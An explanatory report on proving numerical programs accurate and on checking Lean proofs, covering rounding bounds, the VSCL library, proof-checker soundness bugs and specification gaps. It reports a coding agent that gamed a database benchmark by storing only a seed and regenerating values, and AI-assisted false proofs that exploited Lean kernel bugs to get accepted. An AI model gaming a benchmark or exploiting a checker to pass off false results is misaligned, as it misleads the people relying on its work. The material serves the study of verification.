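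## Proving that a numerical program is accurate on all permitted inputs

Unlike a sorting program, which can be exactly right, a numerical program almost always has some error, so its specification has to state how much is acceptable. A proof then has to show that the combined error stays within that limit for every permitted input. Experts had proved such limits for a few small programs before AI systems could help. In 2026 AI systems began to write many such proofs, though few of them cover every step from an equation to the numbers a chip produces.

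### Six links from equation to chip

The heated rod from the refinement test is simple enough to show what a complete proof involves. Its temperature u satisfies −u″ = f, where f is the given heat supply.

| Link | What it establishes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem about real numbers | The equation has exactly one solution | The program may approximate a solution that does not exist, or the wrong one of several |
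| Discretization bound | The exact solution of the grid equations is close to the true temperature | The mesh may be too coarse |
| Rounding bound | The computed numbers are close to the exact solution of the grid equations | Rounding may swamp the answer |
| Source code | The program carries out the method that the proof analyzes | One dropped minus sign makes the other links irrelevant |
| Compiled code | The machine instructions do what the source code prescribes | The compiler may change the order of the operations |
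| Hardware | The chip rounds as the proof assumes | The chip may keep fewer digits than expected |

To bound the discretization error for the rod, let h be the mesh spacing and M the largest absolute value of f″. Replacing u″ with differences between neighboring grid points introduces an error of at most h²M/12 into each equation. When the grid equations are solved, the resulting error in the temperature is at most one-eighth as large, or h²M/96. With f = π² sin(πx), M is π⁴, or about 97.4, and a mesh of nine intervals gives a bound of 0.0125. The actual error was 0.01. The bound holds for every heat supply with the same M, whereas the refinement test covered only this f.

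With 1,000 intervals, the discretization error falls to about one millionth, but the condition number of the grid equations is about 500,000, so a single-precision solver with a backward error of u could have a forward error of about 3%. Someone who checked only the discretization bound would expect six correct digits and might get only one or two.

A proof with a gap can still be useful if the gap is disclosed. *Reusing formal Vlasov-Maxwell proofs to audit plasma simulations* (2026) sorts its claims into Lean-checked theorems, interval bounds computed outside Lean, measurements on simulation codes, and stated assumptions. The step from the continuous equations to a grid is one of the assumptions, so the theorems do not by themselves guarantee anything about a simulation's output.

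### A rounding bound for the dot product

Many proofs about rounding error in linear algebra start from the dot product, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. Suppose a program computes the n products and adds them from left to right. If nothing overflows or underflows, each operation returns its exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u and u is the unit roundoff.

The program rounds the first product when computing it and again in each of the n − 1 additions, for a total of n roundings. It rounds each of the other products at most n times. The computed answer is therefore the sum of the terms xᵢyᵢ, each multiplied by up to n factors of the form (1 + δ).

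Together these factors are at most (1 + u)ⁿ. In the expansion of (1 + u)ⁿ, the coefficient of uᵏ is never more than nᵏ. So if nu is below 1,

(1 + u)ⁿ ≤ 1 + nu + (nu)² + … = 1/(1 − nu)

Subtracting 1 shows that rounding can increase a term by at most a fraction nu/(1 − nu). It can also shrink a term, but by no more than nu. Adding up the terms gives the standard bound:

|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

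This bound has the same form as the grade A requirement for matrix multiplication. If all the terms are positive, the bound limits the relative error of the answer.

For n = 1,000, the factor nu/(1 − nu) is about 0.00006 in single precision. In bfloat16, u is 1/256, so nu is 3.9 and the proof gives no bound. The actual error can also be large. Suppose all the x's and y's are 1, so the answer should be 1,000. The running total reaches 256 correctly, but bfloat16 has no 257, so each further addition rounds back to 256, and the program returns 256.

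The order of the additions greatly affects accuracy. If the program adds neighboring products in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only about 11 roundings. The error bound in bfloat16 is then 4.5%, and the sum of 1,000 ones is exact. The program can also keep the running total in single precision, which many AI chips support.

Worst-case bounds are often pessimistic because rounding errors partly cancel. *Foundational Approaches for End-to-end Formal Verification of Computational Physics* (Jeannin, 2024) treats the errors as independent random variables, which gives tighter bounds that hold with high probability. But users have to check whether a given program's errors behave that way. In the sum of 1,000 ones, every error after the total reaches 256 has the same sign, so the errors accumulate instead of canceling.

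### Proofs that people built

Experts built most of the early tools for such proofs in Coq (now Rocq), and Fountoulakis and colleagues survey them. Flocq is a library of theorems about rounding in any base and at any precision. Gappa, from the same group, automatically bounds the rounding error of a short program and writes a proof that Coq can check. FPTaylor does the same with a different method and can produce proofs for HOL Light, another proof assistant. Gappa and FPTaylor handle a fixed sequence of operations, or loops with a fixed limit, so they would not suit a solver that repeats a step until the residual is small. They would suit the ten-operation exponential that AutoNumerics-Zero found, although its user would also need to bound the error of the formula itself.

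LAProof, another Coq library, proves error bounds for dot products and matrix products, and its bounds account for underflow. It also proves that C code for one routine, which multiplies a vector by a matrix that is mostly zeros, meets the bound. The same group verified the Jacobi method, which solves linear equations by repeated correction, including its stopping test.

Two earlier projects verified even more of the steps between the equation and the computed result. Sylvie Boldo and colleagues verified a C program for the wave equation in 2013, bounding both its discretization error and its rounding error. Fabian Immler's solver for ordinary differential equations, verified in Isabelle, returns a range that contains the true solution.

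The principle behind such a solver is easiest to see in the equation x′ = x with x = 1 at time 0. To advance to time 0.1, the solver first guesses that x stays between 1 and 1.2. Under that assumption, x grows by at most 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, so it actually stays below 1.12, which confirms the guess. Taylor's theorem then gives

x(0.1) = 1 + 0.1 + 0.005 × (a number between 1 and 1.12)

so x(0.1) lies between 1.105 and 1.1056. The true value is 1.10517. Immler's solver accounts for rounding as well and chooses its own time steps. The proof guarantees that the range is correct for every permitted input, but not that it is narrow.

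### How little there was to build on

Libraries of formal mathematics contain very little about numerical methods. Only 13 of the roughly 182,000 theorems in Lean's Mathlib concern them, and these are in two files. One file covers an experimental model of floating-point arithmetic, and the other covers the trapezoidal rule for estimating integrals. Fountoulakis and colleagues found a similar shortage elsewhere. Only 12 of 1,040 entries in Isabelle's main archive and 19 of 593 Coq and Rocq packages concern numerical methods.

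The benchmarks that developers use to compare AI provers also contain almost no numerical methods. Of the 7,091 problems in four popular Lean benchmarks, only one involves a numerical method. That problem covers three steps of an optimization method in exact arithmetic, so it has no rounding error. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore almost no evidence that a model can prove a bound on rounding error.

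### VSCL

Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a Lean library, VSCL, to fill this gap. It had 1.7 million lines in November 2026. Its main source is Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*. VSCL includes claims from all 28 chapters but omits some because they were too vague to formalize or relied on outside work. It also covers parts of books on probability, optimization, and simulating waves and flows.

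The proof of the bound for matrix multiplication uses the bound for multiplying a matrix by a vector, which uses the dot-product bound, which uses a theorem about sums. About three-quarters of the definitions and theorems drawn from Higham's book are used by others in the library.

AI agents write both the statements and the proofs, so the developers separated the two jobs:

1. Agents list the mathematical claims in a chapter, and other agents look for omissions. A difficult claim stays on the list as unfinished work until someone resolves it.
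2. For each claim, an agent records exactly what it asserts and under what conditions, including conditions that appear only in the surrounding text.
3. An agent writes the claim in Lean without attempting a proof.
4. Other agents check whether the Lean statement implies the book's claim and whether the book's claim implies the Lean statement. In more extensive reviews, one agent translates the Lean back into ordinary prose without seeing the book, and another compares the two.
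5. A proving agent receives the approved statement. It can try any strategy but cannot change the statement or its definitions, or add axioms.
6. If a statement or definition turns out to need correcting, it goes back for another review.

The fourth step needs to check both directions. Suppose an agent wrote the dot-product bound only for lists of up to ten numbers. The book's claim would imply this version, but not the reverse. If only the first direction were checked, this much weaker theorem could enter the library under the right name.

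When a claim in a book is false, the agents have to prove a counterexample and a corrected version. The work also revealed that a published survey of randomized algorithms had left out a step needed for one of its bounds. These are good signs, but the reviews are judgments by AI agents, and Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that separate reviewers can make the same mistake.

### Does the library help?

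To test whether VSCL is useful beyond textbooks, Fountoulakis and colleagues took 60 statements from 54 research papers and asked an agent using GPT-6 Sol to prove them. The agent tried each statement three times with access to the library and three times without, and Lean accepted a proof in all 360 attempts.

| Substantial VSCL results that a proof could use | Statements | Change in time | Change in tokens | Change in lines written |
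|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% | +1.8% |
| One | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% | −41.7% |
| Two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% | −59.1% |

The library greatly reduced the effort needed for many proofs, but the agent could succeed without it. For half of the statements, searching it wasted a little effort. The savings could be smaller on other work because the researchers chose papers whose topics match Higham's chapters.

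The perfect success rate also suggests that the shortage of formal numerical analysis is not due to current models being unable to prove such theorems. But the agent received each statement already written in Lean, so the experiment did not test whether it could state the right theorem, which Lean cannot check.

### VERNA

A theorem about an algorithm does not show whether a particular kernel runs that algorithm. The proposed system VERNA would connect the two in three steps. It would first identify the operation, algorithm and arithmetic that a kernel uses. It would then run the kernel on difficult inputs, such as nearly rank-deficient matrices, and compare the errors with the bounds in VSCL. Finally, it would issue a "certificate of trust" that records the tests, inputs, software environment and results.

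An error above a proved bound would be a reason to reject the kernel, but a smaller error would not be enough to accept it, because worst-case bounds are often loose. For a dot product of 1,000 positive numbers in single precision, the bound allows a relative error of 0.006%. A bug could make a kernel lose several digits of accuracy and still leave it within that limit.

VERNA's certificate would be a careful test report, which is weaker than a proof that the kernel is accurate on all permitted inputs. Fountoulakis and colleagues have published VERNA's goal but not its design. Their audit of the GPU competition was a simplified version of the testing step.

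### Lanyon AI's solvers

Lanyon AI, a company that sells verified simulation software, generates a solver and its proofs together. It has released one-, two- and three-dimensional solvers for the advection-diffusion equation, which describes how a substance such as smoke drifts and spreads, and solvers for Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism in curved spacetime. Lanyon's system produced both sets from prompts, and the company describes them as "end-to-end formally verified".

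That phrase leaves unclear which of the six links the proofs cover. Earlier work by two of Lanyon's founders gives some idea of what to look for. *Shock with Confidence* (2025) describes a system that generates solvers for equations of waves and flows and proves properties of those solvers. Some proofs were complete, and others were partial or depended on extra conditions. According to *BEACONS* (2026), the system writes C code and can prove, among other properties, that a solver is stable when the time step is short enough for the grid.

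Stability alone does not limit the error. A simple method for drifting smoke updates each grid cell i with

new uᵢ = (1 − c)uᵢ + c·uᵢ₋₁

where c is the fraction of a cell that the smoke drifts in one step. If c is between 0 and 1, the new value is a weighted average of two old ones, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. This proves, for any starting values, that the numbers never blow up. But with c = ½, a puff of height 1 that starts in a single cell has a peak of only 0.08 after 100 steps. The true puff would still have height 1.

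Before relying on one of Lanyon's solvers, an engineer should look for a theorem that gives a numerical bound on the total error and check whether that bound includes rounding. Without such a theorem, the proofs may still rule out serious mistakes, but the engineer needs a refinement test to estimate the accuracy. This matters because Lanyon AI is targeting aerospace and nuclear energy.

### Connecting the proofs to real machines

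The assumption that each operation is accurate to within a factor of (1 + δ) is itself a claim about how a computer handles bits. FloatLib, a Lean library published in September 2026, models many number formats bit by bit. An October version proves the (1 + δ) rule, under suitable conditions, for bfloat16 and for half, single and double precision. A library by M. A. Tunnell, written mostly by language models under human direction, proves error bounds for several ways of computing sums and dot products in single and double precision.

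TorchLean, described in *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, uses FloatLib. It can prove bounds on a neural network's rounding error under stated assumptions. But when the network runs on a GPU, external code does the calculations, and the proofs do not cover that code.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had language models write GPU kernels for 30 operations from a standard benchmark. A fixed program that uses no language model translates each kernel's source code into Lean, and another translates the PyTorch code that the kernel is meant to replace. An agent then tries to prove that the two return the same single-precision numbers. Some kernels failed this check even though they had passed ordinary tests and could have been proved equivalent if the numbers were treated as exact.

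These proofs show that the kernel agrees with the PyTorch code, but not that either is accurate. If the PyTorch code computes 1 − cos u directly, it wrongly returns 0 for u = 10⁻⁹, and a kernel that also returns 0 passes. The proofs also assume that both sides compute functions such as exponentials identically, which may be false if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. Another tool checks that the kernel's parallel threads do not interfere with one another.

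In *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, Koska, Koska and Koska (2026) verified code one stage later in compilation. They worked with PTX, the low-level language into which NVIDIA's compiler translates a kernel before producing the chip's own instructions. They modeled PTX in Lean and proved the correctness of simple kernels for matrix multiplication, FlashAttention and a three-kernel neural network pipeline. Because the proofs apply to the PTX code, a bug in the translation to PTX cannot undermine them, but a bug in the translation from PTX to the chip's instructions still can.

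### Overflow, compilers and undocumented chips

VSCL's bounds assume that no number overflows or underflows. A user of the library has to show separately that this holds on all permitted inputs. For example, a simple program finds the length of a vector by squaring the entries, adding the squares and taking the square root. For the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰), the length is about 1.4 × 10²⁰, which fits in single precision, but the squares are 10⁴⁰, which is too large, so the program returns infinity. If both entries are 10⁻³⁰, their squares round to 0 and the program returns 0, a relative error of 100%. The verified Jacobi solver includes a check for overflow because the bounds don't cover it.

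Compilers can break a proof by rearranging arithmetic. A method called compensated summation adds a number y to a running total s and then calculates how much rounding lost:

t = s + y
e = (t − s) − y

With s = 10¹⁶ and y = 1 in double precision, t = s + y rounds to 10¹⁶ and e = (t − s) − y is −1, which shows that 1 still has to be added. In exact arithmetic e is always 0. A compiler set to simplify formulas by the rules of ordinary algebra may therefore delete the correction, and the program then loses its proven accuracy. CompCert, the verified C compiler, does not make such changes, but it does not compile GPU kernels.

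Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory won funding in 2025 for two projects on these problems. In one, a team led by Mohit Tekriwal plans to verify programs in the intermediate language of LLVM, a framework used by many compilers, so that the same tools work for several programming languages. In the other, a team led by Ignacio Laguna plans to model the arithmetic of AI chips and predict when a solver moved to such a chip will overflow or divide by zero.

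The arithmetic of AI chips is hard to model because manufacturers do not fully document it. A chip may add several products at once, and the rounding then depends on how many digits it keeps in intermediate results and when it discards the rest. Researchers have written a formal model of three generations of NVIDIA's matrix units and used it to study these details. A proof based on such a model is only as reliable as the model and may not apply to the next generation of chips.

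### When accurate parts make an inaccurate whole

A program may be inaccurate even if every routine in it satisfies a proved bound. In *Accurate Products, Inaccurate Inverse* (November 2026), Zhang inverted a symmetric matrix with a standard method that consists largely of matrix multiplications. Zhang used routines that imitate double precision with 8-bit integers and checked every entry of every product in the main step. All of them easily met the grade B accuracy requirement. Yet the inverse of a matrix of order 4,096 had a relative error of 7%, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for ordinary double-precision multiplication.

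A three-by-three example explains how this can happen. Consider the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (s, s, s), where s is very large, perhaps because the third variable uses a much smaller unit. The method first inverts the bottom-right block, with rows (1, 0) and (s, s). The inverse has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1/s). It then multiplies this inverse by the column (1, s), and the second entry of the product is

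(−1) × 1 + (1/s) × s = 0

Grade B allows an error proportional to the largest entry in the row, 1, times the largest entry in the column, s. For two terms, the bound is 2us, which is 4,096 in double precision when s = 2⁶⁴. The method copies this error, with its sign changed, into the bottom-left corner of the final inverse, where the correct value is 0 and no other entry is larger than 1. Grade A would allow an error of only 4u, because its bound depends on the actual terms, −1 and 1.

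Demmel and colleagues had proved that grade B is good enough for Cholesky factorization, the first half of the same calculation. In the factorization, the large scaling factors affect whole rows or columns of a product, and grade B adjusts for them, but in the inversion a large factor and its reciprocal appear in the same sum, where it cannot. A developer who replaces a multiplication routine therefore has to redo the error analysis of every calculation that uses it, even if the old and new routines have the same grade.

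Zhang confirmed the cause by computing some of the products in ordinary double precision instead. Switching all the products of the type in the example restored full accuracy. Leaving even one of them in the imitation format kept the error above 0.3%, and switching only the other products made no difference.

The test matrices had extreme scale factors, up to 2⁶⁴, but smaller factors also reduce accuracy. The error for a covariance matrix, which records how variables vary together, was about 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the variables' units differed by factors of up to 10¹². On real covariance matrices, the imitation routines lost up to about four digits of accuracy.

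The problem is easy to fix once someone knows about it. Rescaling the matrix by powers of two before inverting it brings the diagonal entries to similar sizes, and this restored the accuracy of nearly all the matrices Zhang tested. The rescaling introduces no rounding error unless a number overflows or underflows. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library also avoids the loss in its automatic mode, which estimates how many digits each product needs. Zhang derived an error bound for a finished inverse that can be computed from only the input, the computed results and the error allowed in each product. The bound certified every accurate run, so a user can check one inverse without a proof that covers all of them.

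## Checking that a machine-checked proof establishes the intended claim

People usually learn of a new theorem from a paper or an announcement. If it comes with a Lean proof, what Lean has checked is a formal statement written in code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to tell whether one supports the other in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project blog. Buzzard asks four questions, which matter most when an AI system wrote the code:

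1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's proof-checker core, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs?

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean that covers all natural numbers. It looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because defining a statement does not require proving it.

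This mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. The proof that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is of the right theorem, which requires a, b and c to be greater than 0, as Asher (2026) shows in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*

A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In effect, the altered version says that there are primes p and q with p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. So p = q = 3 works for every even n from 6 upward, including n = 20, where 6 − 20 counts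 as 0. Six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, but the statement it proves has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

An expert can spot such a slip in a two-line statement, but some statements take thousands of lines. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all such groups, which are basic building blocks of symmetry. The list includes 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, most of which Lean's Mathlib library does not yet define. The statement that Axiom Math's system proved therefore relies on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. In November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, needs over 10,000 lines beyond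 Mathlib.

According to Buzzard, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, that group would be a counterexample and no proof could exist. But a proof rules out only mistakes that would make the theorem false. If the list accidentally included far too many groups, the theorem would be weaker but still provable. For this reason, VSCL's reviewers compare each statement with its source in both directions.

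### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman.

Buzzard points out that for around 38 of those, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published some formalizations before they were finished. In other cases, such as the 9/4 exponent of matrix multiplication, the Lean code covers only part of what the paper proves.

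OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because about 60% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in five.

Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining formalizations would fail any of the four tests, but for many of them, nobody had yet carried out the tests.

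### Does the code compile, and what does it assume?

Outsiders can have serious difficulty compiling a proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine. Buzzard had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles and could in theory delete files.

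Proofs can also stop compiling when Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that when a website with AI-written Lean proofs checked 26 of its own files using Buzzard's questions in November 2026, two no longer compiled under the latest Lean release. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for repeating the checks specified which version of Lean to use.

The third question matters because code can compile without proving much. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean's editor shows two blue check marks next to a proved theorem, but the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, warns that they appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result whose proof is incomplete.

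Lean's #print axioms command lists every axiom a proof depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any others need an explanation. A proof that passes this check can still mislead, because an imported file can redefine notation so that the theorem no longer means what it appears to mean.

Artificial Wasteland found no gaps or added axioms in its 26 files, and all six checkers it used accepted every file. But 13 statements on its web pages claimed more than the files proved. The site's AI agents compared the statements with the files, so they may have missed other overstatements.

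### Is Lean itself reliable?

Buzzard's fourth question concerns bugs in Lean's core, but a proof assistant could also fail because its logic is inconsistent. A logic that can prove one contradiction can prove every statement, so a proof in it would not show that a statement is true.

Thomas Hales, whose formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres took about 20 work-years, discusses Lean's logic in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Most mathematicians learn set theory as the foundation of their subject, but Lean uses a form of type theory. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into a closely related type theory and, with extra axioms about very large infinite sets, how to translate back. If someone derived a contradiction in that type theory, the translation would turn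 it into a contradiction in set theory with those axioms. That would astonish most mathematicians, although nobody can prove it won't happen.

That argument covers the logic but not the program that implements it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a serious bug found in that program in July 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

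The bug involved data types that contain other data types, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list. To handle such a type, Lean's core creates a simpler helper type. Any part of the original definition that did not affect the stored data was missing from the helper type, so the core never checked it. Someone could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove anything.

De Moura calls this a mistake in the program, "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". An ordinary proof was unlikely to run into it, because Lean's front end, which processes what users write, catches the invalid expression. To exploit the bug, a proof had to include code that sends the definition directly to the core. Some people suggested restricting such code. De Moura disagreed, because an attacker could get around the front end in other ways, such as by editing Lean's compiled files, so the core has to reject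 bad proofs wherever they come from.

A week-old version of nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, also accepted the false disproof. Nanoda checks the part of the definition that Lean had skipped, but this version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the hidden expression as valid. That bug had been reported and fixed only a week before Lean's. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

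This case shows why two checkers offer less protection against an AI search than against ordinary mistakes. If each checker missed one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million. But a search that keeps trying until both checkers accept a proof selects for the rare false proofs that both miss.

The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), published a few days earlier, describe another bug in the core, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more, all of which nanoda caught. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), about a bug that made Lean display a very short false proof as checked. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.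 Lean's developers have fixed all of these bugs. AI has evidently made such bugs easier to find, which helps both the people who repair Lean and anyone who wants to get a false proof accepted.

### Comparator, more checkers and Palomar

Lean's manual now classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. For these, *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, recommends a tool called Comparator, which works as follows:

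1. Someone the user trusts writes the theorem's statement in a separate "challenge" file.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot tamper with the rest of the check, and exports the result.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proof is of the statement in the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the proof through Lean's core again, and through nanoda if the user has turned that on.

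According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the Collatz bug also got past Comparator because Comparator relied on the same faulty core. Nanoda is the main protection in such a case, but the sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, leave it off. Comparator's public website has run nanoda by default since the bug, and de Moura advises people who run Comparator themselves to keep both checkers up to date.

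Lean 4.36.0 includes a command that runs six checks on a project. Two use Lean's own core, and the other four use separate programs that are not fully independent. One of these, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because its developer had adapted that part from Lean's code. Another is a translation of a third, con-leche, into a different programming language. Unusually, con-leche has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction.

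Even six good checkers cannot establish whether the challenge file contains the right theorem, and Karazoupis's altered Goldbach conjecture passed all six. The best protection is to make the statement easy for people to read, which is one aim of Palomar, a registry of Lean-checked mathematics that Kim Morrison launched in August 2026. Terence Tao, who announced it on the blog What's new, explained that non-experts in Lean find it hard to tell whether a collection of code proves the claimed result. Palomar's template for new entries puts the statement in a small file, separate from the proof, for people to inspect. This works well if the statement uses only familiar definitions from Mathlib, but for the classification of finite simple groups, someone would still have to read the 5,600 lines.

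### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Buzzard's questions concern only the formal theorem, so the written proof that comes with it could still be wrong even if all the answers are satisfactory.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that when a smooth force acts on a fluid, a solution that starts out smooth can become infinite in a finite time, or "blow up". The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the 166-page paper, and that writing and checking the Lean version took 17 more. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) scales up an old rule of thumb to estimate that people would have needed about 130,000 hours for the Lean version.

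Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof, and so cannot establish that the written proof is correct. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim to have found a mistake in the written proof.

A simple example uses the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof of this factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. An AI system that has to produce a valid Lean proof has a strong incentive to repair or replace a faulty argument, and the original may remain uncorrected.

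Bastounis and colleagues identify two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first concerns an equation whose solution depends on a given function F. The paper bounds the solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker.

The paper's version can be checked by hand. If F is written as a sum of waves and has m + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency k has size at most a constant times k^−(m + 4). Solving the equation can multiply this by about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by kᵐ, which leaves k⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about k⁻². The sum of 1/k² over all frequencies is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The written proof is right, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it.

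The second mismatch is in a step toward showing that two solutions are identical. The paper bounds an integral using the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also uses how quickly this difference varies in space, and its proof is different and avoids a theorem that the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. The two mismatches support this, but the researchers go too far in suggesting that a Lean proof may offer no confidence in a written argument, because Lean does confirm a written lemma when the formal lemma matches it. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. This result is about all conceivable texts, so it doesn't prevent people from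 comparing a particular paper with its Lean code. Once the researchers had told GPT-6 Astra where to look, it described each mismatch in under four minutes.

OpenAI describes its code as "formalizations of the results presented" in its papers, so the formal proofs may differ from the published ones. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also differs from the papers on which it is based. Asher used pairs of AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with those papers. It follows the same broad strategy, but proves some intermediate results only in the special cases it needs. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error.

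Someone who needs only the main Navier–Stokes theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but using the four-derivative bound in other work requires checking that bound separately.

### When the specification is wrong

A verified program can fail because its requirements are wrong, just as a theorem can have the wrong statement. Unlike a theorem, it can also fail because it has to run on a real machine. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call these problems the requirement gap and the model gap in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what the people responsible want. The model gap is the difference between the environment the developers assume and the one in which the program will run.

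Their main example is the database mentioned earlier, a key-value store that became six times faster by not storing its data. The benchmark used values that a simple formula could generate from a starting number, or seed. The coding agent's program kept only the seed and regenerated each value when the benchmark read it.

Both gaps contributed. Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to write down the requirement that the store keep whatever values its users supply. The benchmark also used predictable values, unlike the photographs and bank records that real users store. Adding the missing requirement alone would not have exposed the program, because it would still have passed the benchmark. Testing with unpredictable values would have exposed it, but the requirements would still have been incomplete.

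Krentsel and colleagues distinguish a third problem, the evaluation gap, in which a check accepts a program that violates its written requirements under the assumed conditions. A sound proof closes this gap. The proof does not cover the other two problems, and adding AI reviewers does little to solve them if the reviewers all work from the same incomplete documents.

The model gap can affect even carefully verified software. In *who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, a programmer describes asking Claude to attack a compression library verified in Lean. Over 19 hours, Claude ran about 106 million tests on unusual inputs and found a memory error and four inputs that crashed the program. The memory error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. The library's proofs assumed the runtime worked.

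Mathematics has almost no model gap, because a theorem is about the formal system itself and not about a machine. The requirement gap remains, and Buzzard's first question is about that gap. For software, Krentsel and colleagues argue that people can close both gaps only if the task is tightly limited. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last eight bits of the sum. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the right answer to each is beyond dispute. But even here, a proof that the sums are right doesn't cover the circuit's speed or power use.

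### Why numerical linear algebra is an easier case

Numerical linear algebra is closer to the adder than to the database. Fountoulakis and colleagues accept that software in general can pass its evaluation and still fail in use, and that AI agents will make this worse, but they argue that numerical software has special properties and that its developers can draw on a long history of mathematical theory.

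Krentsel and colleagues list several conditions that make the gaps easier to narrow, and linear algebra meets most of them. One is an authoritative statement of what people want. The equation Ax = b defines the right answer for every invertible matrix, while no equation defines what users want from a database. Another condition is an existing program to compare against, such as NVIDIA's QR routine, which met the GPU competition's requirement on every input in the audit. Linear algebra also has proved bounds on how far a correct program's answer may be from the exact one, which most software lacks.

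Most of the failures in the GPU competition were therefore evaluation gaps, because the requirement was clear but the tests missed kernels that violated it. Better tests can catch more of these violations, and a proof that a kernel meets the requirement can rule them out.

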